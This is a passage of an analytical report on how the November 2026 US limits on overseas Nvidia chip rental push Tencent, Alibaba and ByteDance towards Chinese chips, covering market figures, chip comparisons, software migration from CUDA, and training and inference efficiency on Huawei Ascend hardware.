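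Nvidia has offered to help enforce the rule. According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, the company said it would apply the licensing requirement to data centres around the world that serve restricted countries. It will also require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. Nvidia can therefore make this control more effective even if it thinks that controls help Huawei. The scandal over its dealings with Megaspeed has left it in a poor position to resist the rule.

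Outside Nvidia, Rakesh Kumar had called the chip controls a failure in *Fortune* in October 2026, a month before the rule. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agreed that American pressure could backfire by accelerating the move to domestic chips. They also said that US officials were using the controversy over Huang as a pretext for tighter controls they had long wanted. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and would probably have published the same prediction whether or not Chinese chips were improving.

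Alibaba's Eddie Wu gave the most specific forecast. He said T-Head's current chips could already support training even very large models, and that once production ramped up Alibaba would be better able to "control and pace the speed" at which it develops new ones. That would be an advantage even if the chips were slower than Nvidia's, because a company can plan around slow chips if it knows how much computing it will have in 2029, which it can't predict with much confidence if it depends on US licences.

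Wu also suggested that growth in cloud revenue, which was 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba kept its targets for 2030, including $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers. But when analysts asked how the rule might affect the Qwen models, Wu said it was "too early at this stage" to know.

Almost everyone who makes this case has money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame. Lau and Wu were also speaking to investors who had just learned that the companies might lose a major source of computing. These interests don't make the reasoning wrong, and the point about large orders is sound economics. But they are a reason to trust the forecasts of when Chinese chips will catch up less than Lau's admission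 that his next model will be late.

### A shift mostly on paper

A company can change its budget in an afternoon, but a chip takes months to make and a new factory takes years to build. This is the starting point for the third view, which has no prominent named advocate, although Reuters' anonymous sources come close to it with their doubts about Chinese production. Its reasoning is shorter:

1. Chinese chipmakers already sell as many advanced chips as they can get made.
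2. More money from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will not increase that number much in 2027.
3. The companies are therefore losing Nvidia computing without being able to replace all of it, and China as a whole will have less computing than it would have had.

Suppose that Chinese designers can deliver a million chips in 2027 and have customers for all of them. Tencent then tries to buy some with several billion yuan it had meant to spend on Nvidia. It might outbid a start-up or a state telecoms company, but there would still be only a million chips. The extra money would raise the price and change who gets them. Tencent's accounts would show a successful move to domestic suppliers, but another buyer would have fewer chips than it needed.

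The November rule pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, but it may also reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrows the ways foreign foundries can make advanced chips for designers that the US has not approved.

Several of the companies' plans are consistent with a fall in total computing. Three sources told Reuters they expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to AsiaOne. If the companies could buy all the Chinese chips they wanted, they would have less reason to cut back.

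They might have had other reasons, though. Tencent's investment in AI was already reducing its profits, and its adjusted profit fell 6% in the third quarter, according to 财新网. A company in that position might have slowed its spending in 2027 even without any US rule. Lower spending also doesn't show how much computing power a company will have, because chips it paid for in 2026 may not be in use until 2027.

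The companies have also not yet settled the amounts they plan to shift. If BIS approves a good share of the licence applications, they could put some of the money back into renting Nvidia's chips before any Chinese chipmaker receives it.

### Short-run losses and long-run gains

These views conflict less than their holders suggest. Lau holds both the first and the second, and Wu similarly forecasts that revenue will dip and then recover. The third view also supports the first in the short run, since a chip shortage would delay new models just as slow chips would.

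The same policy can cause both a loss and a gain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Chinese company would have 100 units of computing in 2027 if it could keep renting Nvidia's chips, and that this would grow by 40% a year. Without the rentals, it starts with 70 units. The table compares two rates at which its supply of Chinese chips might then grow.

| Computing available | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
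|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Nvidia rentals, growing 40% a year | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 |
| Chinese chips only, growing 60% a year | 70 | 112 | 179 | 287 | 459 |
| Chinese chips only, growing 50% a year | 70 | 105 | 158 | 236 | 354 |

At 60% growth, the company has more computing in 2030 than it would have had with the rentals, and by the end of 2031 it has made up all of the earlier loss. At 50%, it doesn't catch up until 2033. In both cases, it is clearly behind in 2028. Whether and when the company gains depends heavily on how fast the supply of Chinese chips grows.

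The dates matter because Scott and Moolenaar talk about AI as a race. If the next three years largely decide who leads, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2030 will be too late to help, and the controls will have worked. If the competition goes on for decades, Beijing may think a domestic chip industry is worth three years of slower models.

The main disagreement is over whether the controls make Chinese chip supply grow faster. Huang thinks they do, because they give Huawei a protected market. Amodei's position suggests that withholding manufacturing equipment as well as chips could prevent this. If that works, Chinese designers will have guaranteed customers but nowhere to make the chips those customers want. The third view would then apply to several years, not just 2027.

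### The four questions in dispute

Which view comes closest to the truth depends on four questions of fact.

**Was the shift already under way?** If Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still committed to Nvidia until November and then changed course, the rule forced them to, as the setback view assumes. If they had been moving to Chinese chips for a year or more, the rule did less to slow them down and less to help Huawei. If Beijing was the main cause of that earlier shift, Huang's remedy of allowing more American sales would not win back much of the market, because the Chinese government could keep discouraging purchases.

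**Are the chips good enough?** If Chinese chips can train leading models at a reasonable cost, customers would have little reason to return to Nvidia, which would support the view that the shift builds up the industry. If the chips are good only for inference, the companies can keep their existing services running but will release new models later, which is closer to the setback view. Quality matters much less to the third view, because even an excellent chip doesn't help a company that can't get it.

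If Chinese suppliers can't make many more chips in 2027, the shift is mostly a change of plans for now, and the companies lose more computing power than a comparison of individual chips would suggest. If output can rise quickly, the effect again depends on quality. Good chips would support Lau's prediction, while poor ones would leave the companies with slower training. His prediction is compatible with a shortage that lasts one year but would be hard to reconcile with one that lasts five.

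**How much money moves?** Chinese chipmakers gain most if the redirected budgets are large relative to their current sales and come as firm orders or advance payments, which a chip designer can use to reserve factory capacity. That would support the second view even if few extra chips appeared in 2027. A small sum would matter less to the chip industry, though losing the rentals could still hurt the companies that relied on them. If total spending falls by more than the amount that moves to Chinese suppliers, the third view gains support, because the companies would be giving up computing they had found no way to replace.

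## Was the shift already under way?

The shift was already under way inside China. By November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had spent four years making Nvidia's data-centre chips harder to buy there, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were turning to Chinese chips, mostly for inference. But the companies could still train models on Nvidia's best hardware by renting it abroad, and there is little sign that they were giving this up before the US government intervened. How much of the shift can be attributed to the November rule therefore depends on how much of their 2027 budgets the companies had meant to spend on renting chips abroad.

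### US controls and the H20

The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's leading AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with modified versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, but the US restricted those too a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance but fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

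In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. The same month, Chinese regulators asked local companies to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips. These policy changes gave Chinese companies planning data centres two years ahead good reason to look for another supplier.

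### The Chinese government's buying guidance

The Chinese guidance has varied in strength. Officials told ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and the search company Baidu to cut back on foreign AI chips and buy more domestic ones, according to two people who worked with the companies and spoke to The Information. The August 2025 request and the later ban on Nvidia chips in ByteDance's new data centres went further.

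China's competition regulator added to the pressure on 15 September 2025, when it said that Nvidia had broken antitrust rules and the terms of China's approval for its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese giant Tencent announces domestic AI chip push*. The government is also a large customer. In *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, Gao (2026) described a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of the core technologies, including chips.

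Most of what outsiders know about the guidance comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell whether it is an order or a strong hint. The H200 is better evidence of how much the guidance matters, because the US government had already approved the chip's export to China.

### The H200

The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 but is far more powerful. After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the arrangement put a 25% tariff on them when they entered the United States on their way to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

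No chips had arrived by mid-June. Chinese officials were discouraging the purchases to help domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters reporting cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). In July The Information reported that officials had partly relented, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 across all companies. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

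Some chips then got through. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to one person cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Two people said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland, so those chips had presumably cleared the American controls and were waiting for Chinese approval.

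On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. The decision could reflect the Chinese refusals, caution in Washington after the Megaspeed scandal, or both. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

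Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales of $2.4 billion were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

The revenue also seems too low for the Hong Kong stockpile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits reasonably well with several companies receiving 10,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in a different quarter or not recorded them yet, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

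Even a stockpile half that size would support the same conclusion. Nvidia did not regain the Chinese market after the US permitted sales, because the Chinese government would not let most of the chips in. This counts against Jensen Huang's remedy of allowing more American sales, at least while Chinese policy stays the same.

Chinese companies still seemed to want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow into China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. This is one person's account of an unofficial market, but sellers would struggle to ask such prices if customers saw Chinese chips as a full substitute.

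### China's response to the November rule

The Chinese government protested the day after the US announced its limits on overseas rental. The commerce ministry said the US had "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, though neither it nor the foreign ministry named any. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law outside the United States, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

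The timing may have shaped the wording. Xi was about to host Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and a trade truce between the two countries was due to end in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A threat of countermeasures gives Chinese negotiators something they can offer to withdraw.

The Chinese government objected to losing access to chips that it is keeping out of its own country. It may well have found renting abroad convenient, because a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia can still train a competitive model while leaving the market inside China to Huawei and Cambricon. None of the guidance described above told companies to stop renting abroad, and the commerce ministry called this kind of business normal. So if rental spending falls in 2027, Chinese policy is unlikely to be the direct cause.

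### Market figures from before the rule

Three sets of figures describe the Chinese market before November, and none measures the budgets of these three companies.

The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to a Reuters report cited by eWeek. The investment bank Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would drop from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. The Bloomberg Intelligence survey of July 2026 measured executives' own budgets rather than market share.

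| Source | Period | What it measures | Chinese suppliers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | AI server market in China | 41% | 55% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | AI chip market in China | Not given | About 40% |
| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | AI chip market in China | Huawei alone, over 50% | About 8% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Mid-2026 | Executives' accelerator budgets | 30% | Not given |
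| Bloomberg Intelligence | Following 12 months (plans) | Executives' accelerator budgets | 46% | Not given |

IDC and Bernstein disagree by about 15 percentage points on Nvidia's share in 2025. They probably count different things, such as servers versus chip sales, so it would be wrong to combine the two series to show a fall from 55% to 8%. Bernstein's forecast also depends on how many H200s the Chinese government lets in. Both series show Nvidia's share falling, though it was still the largest single supplier in IDC's 2025 figures.

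The Bloomberg Intelligence survey is weaker evidence about Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance than its headline suggests. According to Gao, it covered 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. A bank that runs a customer-service model can switch to Chinese chips much more easily than a company training a rival to the best American models. Bloomberg Intelligence lists Tencent and Alibaba among the companies best placed to profit from the change, treating them as sellers of computing as well as buyers.

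A rising domestic share doesn't necessarily mean less money for Nvidia. In the survey, the foreign share of accelerator budgets falls from 70% to 54%. If total budgets grew by 30% over the same period, foreign suppliers would receive about as much as before (0.54 × 1.3 ≈ 0.70). Such growth is plausible, since 80% of the executives said their infrastructure spending was already over budget, mostly because of AI.

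Estimates of the market in China presumably also leave out the servers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing in China, 41 of them from Chinese chips, and rents another 50 units in Malaysia, all from Nvidia chips. A survey of Chinese data centres would put the domestic share at 41%, but Chinese chips would provide only 27% of all the computing the company uses. The company could move to Chinese chips at home and still use more Nvidia chips overall.

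### What the companies said and ordered

The companies' statements fit this pattern of using Chinese chips at home while still wanting Nvidia's. In August 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough training chips in stock and "many options" for inference. A month later Tencent Cloud's president, Qiu Yuepeng, said the company had "fully adapted" its computing infrastructure to mainstream Chinese chips. Another executive said Tencent was working with several Chinese chip companies and would use the most suitable hardware for each task. Tencent did not name the chips, as Tom's Hardware observed, and adapting its infrastructure to them does not show how many it had bought.

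By May 2026 the statements were about supply. Yoo, a reporter for the Korean news site Digital Today, wrote that Tencent's James Mitchell described Chinese chips as "becoming more available each month". Tencent expected its capital spending to accelerate as the chips arrived, especially in the second half of the year. Its accounts show third-quarter capital spending almost as high as in the whole first half, which is consistent with that forecast, though not all of the money went on chips. One of Reuters' sources said in the December story on AsiaOne that Huawei was already Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026.

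Alibaba said in the same month that its in-house chip had entered mass production and that it might sell servers containing the chip to other companies. ByteDance was developing its own inference chips by June. It was also in talks to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, and was evaluating chips from Baidu's subsidiary Kunlunxin, according to Reuters reporting cited by TrendForce.

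All of these companies had a reason to sound enthusiastic about Chinese chips. Regulators wanted them to buy the chips, and investors wanted reassurance that they would not run out of computing power. Their orders, which are harder to explain as public relations, show that they still wanted Nvidia's products.

In October 2026, less than a month before the rule, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. At list price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). This count is firmer than The Information's, which covered all Chinese companies.

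The $35 billion is a poor guide to what they expected to spend, though. *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners it might supply only 5% to 10% of what customers ordered and would make at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027. At about $11,400 a card, 5% to 10% of the three companies' 3 million-card order would cost them $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion in total. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reported in November that Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.

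Buyers often order more than they need when they expect rationing, so some of the 3 million cards ordered were probably surplus. Even so, companies that were leaving Nvidia by choice would hardly have ordered so many of a less powerful card. Tencent was also trying to lease chips from Oracle at about the same time.

### How much to credit to the rule

By autumn 2026, a Chinese company had three main legal ways to get Nvidia computing power, and the November rule directly affects only one of them.

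| Route | Main limit before November 2026 | What changed in November |
|---|---|---|
| H200s for data centres in China | Chinese import approvals | Nvidia stopped shipping them |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards | Nvidia's output | No new legal limit |
| Chips rented abroad | Few legal limits on the customer | US licence required for large volumes |

The rule therefore can't explain why the companies bought so few H200s, but it is the most likely explanation for any large fall in chip rental. By limiting rental, it probably also extends the shift to model training. Chinese officials had already steered inference towards Chinese chips, but earlier policies had largely left training alone, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

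Reuters also describes a change of plan, which the longer trend may not explain. If Tencent drew up its 2027 budget in the autumn, it already knew about the import approvals, the buying guidance and the growing supply of Chinese chips, and its original plan to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips would have taken them into account. The longer trend could then explain why the Nvidia budget was not larger, but something newer would have to explain why Tencent wanted to cut it. Reuters does not report when any of the companies made its original plan, so this argument depends on an assumption about timing.

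The rule may not be the only newer cause. Within about two weeks, Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease, Nvidia capped its partners' rentals to Chinese customers, the Commerce Department released the rule, and Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s. Reuters' sources describe decisions made after all four events. They did not say how much each one mattered, and the companies would have had reason to revise their budgets even without the rule.

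Knowing what those budgets were meant to pay for would help, but Reuters gives only hints. It describes Alibaba's Nvidia budget as "planned overseas spending", which suggests that the limits on rental matter a great deal there. The purpose of Tencent's 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, is less clear. If it was mostly for rent, the rule threatens most of it. If it was for chips that Tencent would own in China, it would pay for about 150,000 H200s at the assumed price of $30,000, about 15 times as many as each of the large internet companies had obtained. Tencent would then have been counting on the Chinese government to relax its approvals or on Nvidia to deliver far more RTX cards, and the money might have moved to Chinese suppliers anyway. There isn't enough information to judge ByteDance's case.

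The Chinese government could still reverse part of the shift. The H200 chips reported in Hong Kong in early November outnumber those Tencent had hoped to rent from Oracle six to one, though they are older than the Blackwell chips now available abroad. If officials let them into the mainland, the companies could train on them at home, where the November rule does not apply, and would need fewer Chinese chips in 2027. The rule moves training budgets to Huawei and its Chinese competitors partly because the government has also decided to keep most of the H200s out.

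## Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Chinese chips can already handle much of the inference that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance need, and they can also train large models. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, used 8,192 Huawei chips in 2026 to train a model with 285 billion parameters. But training with Chinese hardware takes more chips, electricity and engineering work than training with the Nvidia hardware that the companies rent abroad. Unless the companies can replace each Nvidia chip they lose with several Chinese ones, their next models will probably take longer to train.

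### Why training is harder than inference

A model first processes the user's prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the chip can work on all the tokens together. Writing the answer depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to fetch the parameters it needs for each new token.

Suppose a model uses 17 billion parameters per token and stores each one in a single byte, so the chip must read 17 gigabytes for every token. Huawei's Ascend 910C can read 3,200 gigabytes a second from its memory, and Nvidia's B300 can read 8,000:

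910C: 3,200 ÷ 17 ≈ 188 tokens a second

B300: 8,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 471 tokens a second

These are upper limits for one user on one chip. In practice, a chip serves many users at once and can use the parameters it has fetched for several of them, so its total output is higher. The Chinese chip is slower, but an operator can compensate by buying more chips, since groups of chips serving different users don't have to wait for one another.

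In training, each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups must combine their results before any can begin the next step. The links between chips therefore matter nearly as much as the chips themselves, and one slow or faulty chip can delay thousands of others.

China Telecom's engineers measured one of these effects in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). In their clusters, ordinary processors prepare the data and hand out work to the AI chips, and background software sometimes delayed those processors. Moving the background work to separate processor cores, and giving each training task its own cores, raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips. The gain was 5–10% on 8,192 chips, probably because more chips had been waiting whenever one fell behind.

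### The chips compared

Nvidia, Huawei and some research groups publish reasonably full figures for their hardware. Alibaba's T-Head publishes much less. In September 2026 it unveiled the Zhenwu V900, which Eddie Wu called the most powerful AI chip in China. T-Head says the V900 is three times as fast as the Zhenwu M890, which came out in May (赵, 2026, *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*). But T-Head has not said how many operations per second the M890 performs, and Downing noted that even a theoretical figure for the V900 was missing (2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*).

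The table gives the makers' figures unless another source is named. The Nvidia B300 represents the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the GB300 systems in Tencent's deal with Nscale use this type of processor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the B300's computing power, and *StrataCL* (2026) gives the 910C's memory figures. The Cambricon figure comes from *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

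| Chip | Available | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | About 780 GB/s | Huawei; *StrataCL* |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | May 2026 | A third of the V900's | Not given | Not given | Not given | 赵 |
| T-Head Zhenwu V900 | Early 2027 | Not given | 216 GB | Not given | 1,200 GB/s | 赵 |
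| Cambricon MLU590 | Before 2026 | Not given | 64 GB | Not given | Not given | 钛媒体 |
| Enflame L600 | Shown July 2025 | Not given | 144 GB | 3.6 TB/s | Not given | Enflame |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | About 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | *Beam Model Technical Report*; Nvidia |

A B300 has 2.8 times the computing power of a 910C and somewhat more than twice its memory, memory bandwidth and link speed. To match the computing power of the 6,000 Nvidia processors in the Nscale deal, Tencent would need about 17,000 910Cs. The gap is wider for models that can run at 4-bit precision, because the B300 has a fast 4-bit mode and the 910C doesn't. The 910C is much closer to the H200, the older Nvidia chip that the Chinese government has mostly kept out of the country.

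The V900 should narrow the gap. It has more memory than Nvidia's B200, though less than the newer B300. 钛媒体 presents exceeding the B200's memory as a first for a Chinese chip. The V900 also handles numbers as short as 4 bits, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). But memory size is a poor guide to speed, and 钛媒体 noted that Alibaba had released no power consumption figure or independent tests. The V900 won't enter mass production until the first quarter of 2027, so it can't replace much rented computing before the middle of that year.

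Huawei's Ascend 950 has followed the 910C, and the company has brought forward a version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027. The large training runs described below used the 910C in every case where the chip is identified.

Inconsistent counting also complicates comparisons. Each 910C contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, with 64 GB of memory apiece. *StrataCL* counts the pair as one processor, while *IndexServe* (2026) counts each die, so the same Huawei system has 384 processors in one paper and 768 in the other. A cluster of "8,000 Ascend processors" could therefore have half the computing power a reader assumes.

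### Larger clusters, more power and more faults

Huawei competes with Nvidia's faster chips by linking more of its own. Its CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips in 48 servers so closely that they can work almost like one machine. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes each server as holding eight 910Cs, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips that carry data between them. A second layer of switches connects the servers. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only communication equipment.

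Each chip in Huawei's system can perform about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the whole system can perform roughly 300,000 trillion. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the generation before the GB300, can perform about 180,000 trillion. Huawei's system has 1.7 times the computing power but uses 5.3 times as many chips.

SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts, against 145 for the Nvidia rack. The Huawei system also does more computing, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. At an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 2.4 million yuan a year, against 1.1 million for enough Nvidia racks to match it. The difference is small beside the price of several hundred AI chips. Power is more likely to be a problem where a data centre has a fixed grid connection, because it could fit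 in less computing than with Nvidia's hardware.

CloudMatrix's advantage weakens beyond 384 chips because the links between systems are much slower than those inside them. China Telecom's engineers therefore kept the most frequent data exchanges within each system and sent only combined results between systems. In a test on 1,024 processors, this shortened each training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Part of the gain came from no longer splitting the model's layers between groups of chips that had to wait for one another.

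The newer Chinese systems are designed to connect more chips over fast links. The Ascend 960 version joins 4,096 chips, according to 钛媒体, and T-Head says its switches can connect more than a thousand V900s at full speed. Alibaba says a single cluster can hold 500,000 V900s, but most of them would have to communicate over slower connections.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. IBM found that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). With eight chips per server, a cluster of 8,192 910Cs would have 1,024 servers. If servers failed at the rate IBM found, 20 to 51 of them would break down each month, or one every 14 to 35 hours. About 2,900 B300s would provide the same peak computing power in 364 servers, and at the same failure rate, a server would break down every 40 to 100 hours.

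How much this matters depends on how quickly engineers can restart the job. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 newly introduced accelerators on which an interrupted job took 2.5 hours to resume in March 2025, when operators did everything by hand. By July, automatic fault detection had cut that to less than ten minutes. With 20 to 51 failures a month, restarts would take up 7–18% of the cluster's time at the March speed and about 1% or less at the July speed, although the developer would also lose any work done since the model was last saved. A well-run Chinese cluster can probably keep these losses small, but a company that is new to the hardware should expect larger ones in the first few months.

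### Moving software from CUDA

Developers usually write AI models in tools such as PyTorch, which don't depend on a particular chip. PyTorch calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has well-tested kernels for almost every operation. A team moving to Huawei's Ascend chips may have to change little of its PyTorch code, but CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, must have a correct and reasonably fast kernel for every operation the model uses.

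Writing a good kernel is difficult. *CANN Bench* (2026) explains that the programmer has to decide how to divide the data, when to move each piece between the chip's different memories, and how to keep the chip's matrix and vector units busy at the same time. New model families tend to bring new operations, so some of this work has to be repeated for each family.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two inference jobs to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors. Both used versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one to grade other models' answers and the other to answer questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the software that connects Ascend chips to vLLM, a popular program for running models. Yu also turned off several features meant to make the system faster because they gave wrong results or crashed.

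One of the faults corrupted the model's output without producing an error message. It appeared only when Yu split the model between two groups of processors, an arrangement the reference setup had never used. Under heavy load, the chips also reported internal errors that stopped the program and forced a restart. Yet the image model eventually scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, and matched or exceeded its score in the original software.

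Yu was one researcher with one machine, and the software was changing quickly. Tencent and ByteDance would probably finish the same work faster, because they have large engineering teams and Huawei has good reason to help such big customers. Tencent said in 2025 that it had already adapted its infrastructure to mainstream Chinese chips. But the bugs Yu found came from unusual combinations of features, which developers of new models are the most likely to use.

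AI coding tools could reduce the work of migration, but general-purpose models rarely wrote a working Ascend kernel at the first attempt. In published tests, they succeeded at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 44–53% for CUDA, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026). In *AscendCraft*, Ge (2026) attributed the difference partly to sparse documentation and a lack of public examples to learn from. Ge's system had the model write in a simpler language first and then translated the result, and 46.2% of its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard ones. *CANNBot-CAKE* describes a Huawei tool that generates, tests and repairs kernels. First-attempt scores therefore understate what a coding agent can do when allowed to correct its mistakes.

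Tencent and ByteDance split their orders among several chipmakers, which adds work because each design needs its own fast kernels. *KernelGenBench* (2026) found that coding systems that did well on one company's chips did not necessarily do well on another's, so a team can't assume that its experience with Ascend will carry over to other chips.

### Inference on Chinese chips

Tencent made the strongest public claim about inference. On the November earnings call, James Mitchell said that domestic chips could efficiently run "highly efficient models like Tencent's Hy4 flash", as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) paraphrased him. He added that these chips were producing tokens far faster than Tencent had expected a year earlier.

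Hy4 flash is an easy case, however, because it presumably needs much less computing per token than the full Hy4 model. It costs 95% less, according to 卫夕指北. Martin Lau also limited his assurance, saying that the domestic supply chain should cover inference particularly for the company's smaller, more efficient models. Neither executive is reported to have said how well the full Hy4 runs on Chinese chips, or how many tokens a chip produces. Some of the improvement must come from better models and software, which would make Nvidia's chips more productive too.

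Still, the claim is believable. Inference can tolerate slower chips, and Chinese developers can design their models around the hardware's weaknesses. China Telecom's engineers describe the 910C as strong at multiplying matrices but relatively limited in vector calculations and memory bandwidth. They changed their 285-billion-parameter model to look back at only a small, selected part of the text and to reuse that selection between layers. In simulations with prompts of about 256,000 tokens, these changes let the chips process prompts 4.68 times as fast.

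The same changes made the model write only 1.27 times as fast, because they cut reading from memory by only a fifth. The simulation leaves out some of the overhead of a real service, so the true gains may be smaller. The results suggest that model design can help a lot with reading long documents, but less with writing long answers. AI agents do both, so a product like Tencent's WorkBuddy may be harder to move to Chinese chips than a simple chatbot.

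### Training on Chinese chips

Engineers measure the efficiency of a training run by the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation. This is called model FLOPs utilisation:

Utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses for that token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and training involves the equivalent of three passes through the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for utilisation above 40% and looking for problems if it is below 30%. Utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data and waiting.

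Four technical papers describe large models trained on Ascend chips:

| Model | Paper's date | Chips | Type of training | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | May 2025 | About 6,000 | Full training | 30.0% utilisation |
| TeleChat3-MoE, 105 billion to over a trillion | December 2025 | Thousands | Full training | Speed rose almost in line with cluster size |
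| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | July 2026 | CloudMatrix384 hardware | Further training of a finished model | 34.22% utilisation, up from 11.67% |
| Xing 4, 285 billion | November 2026 | 8,192 | Pretraining | Best test on 1,024 processors cut step time by a third |

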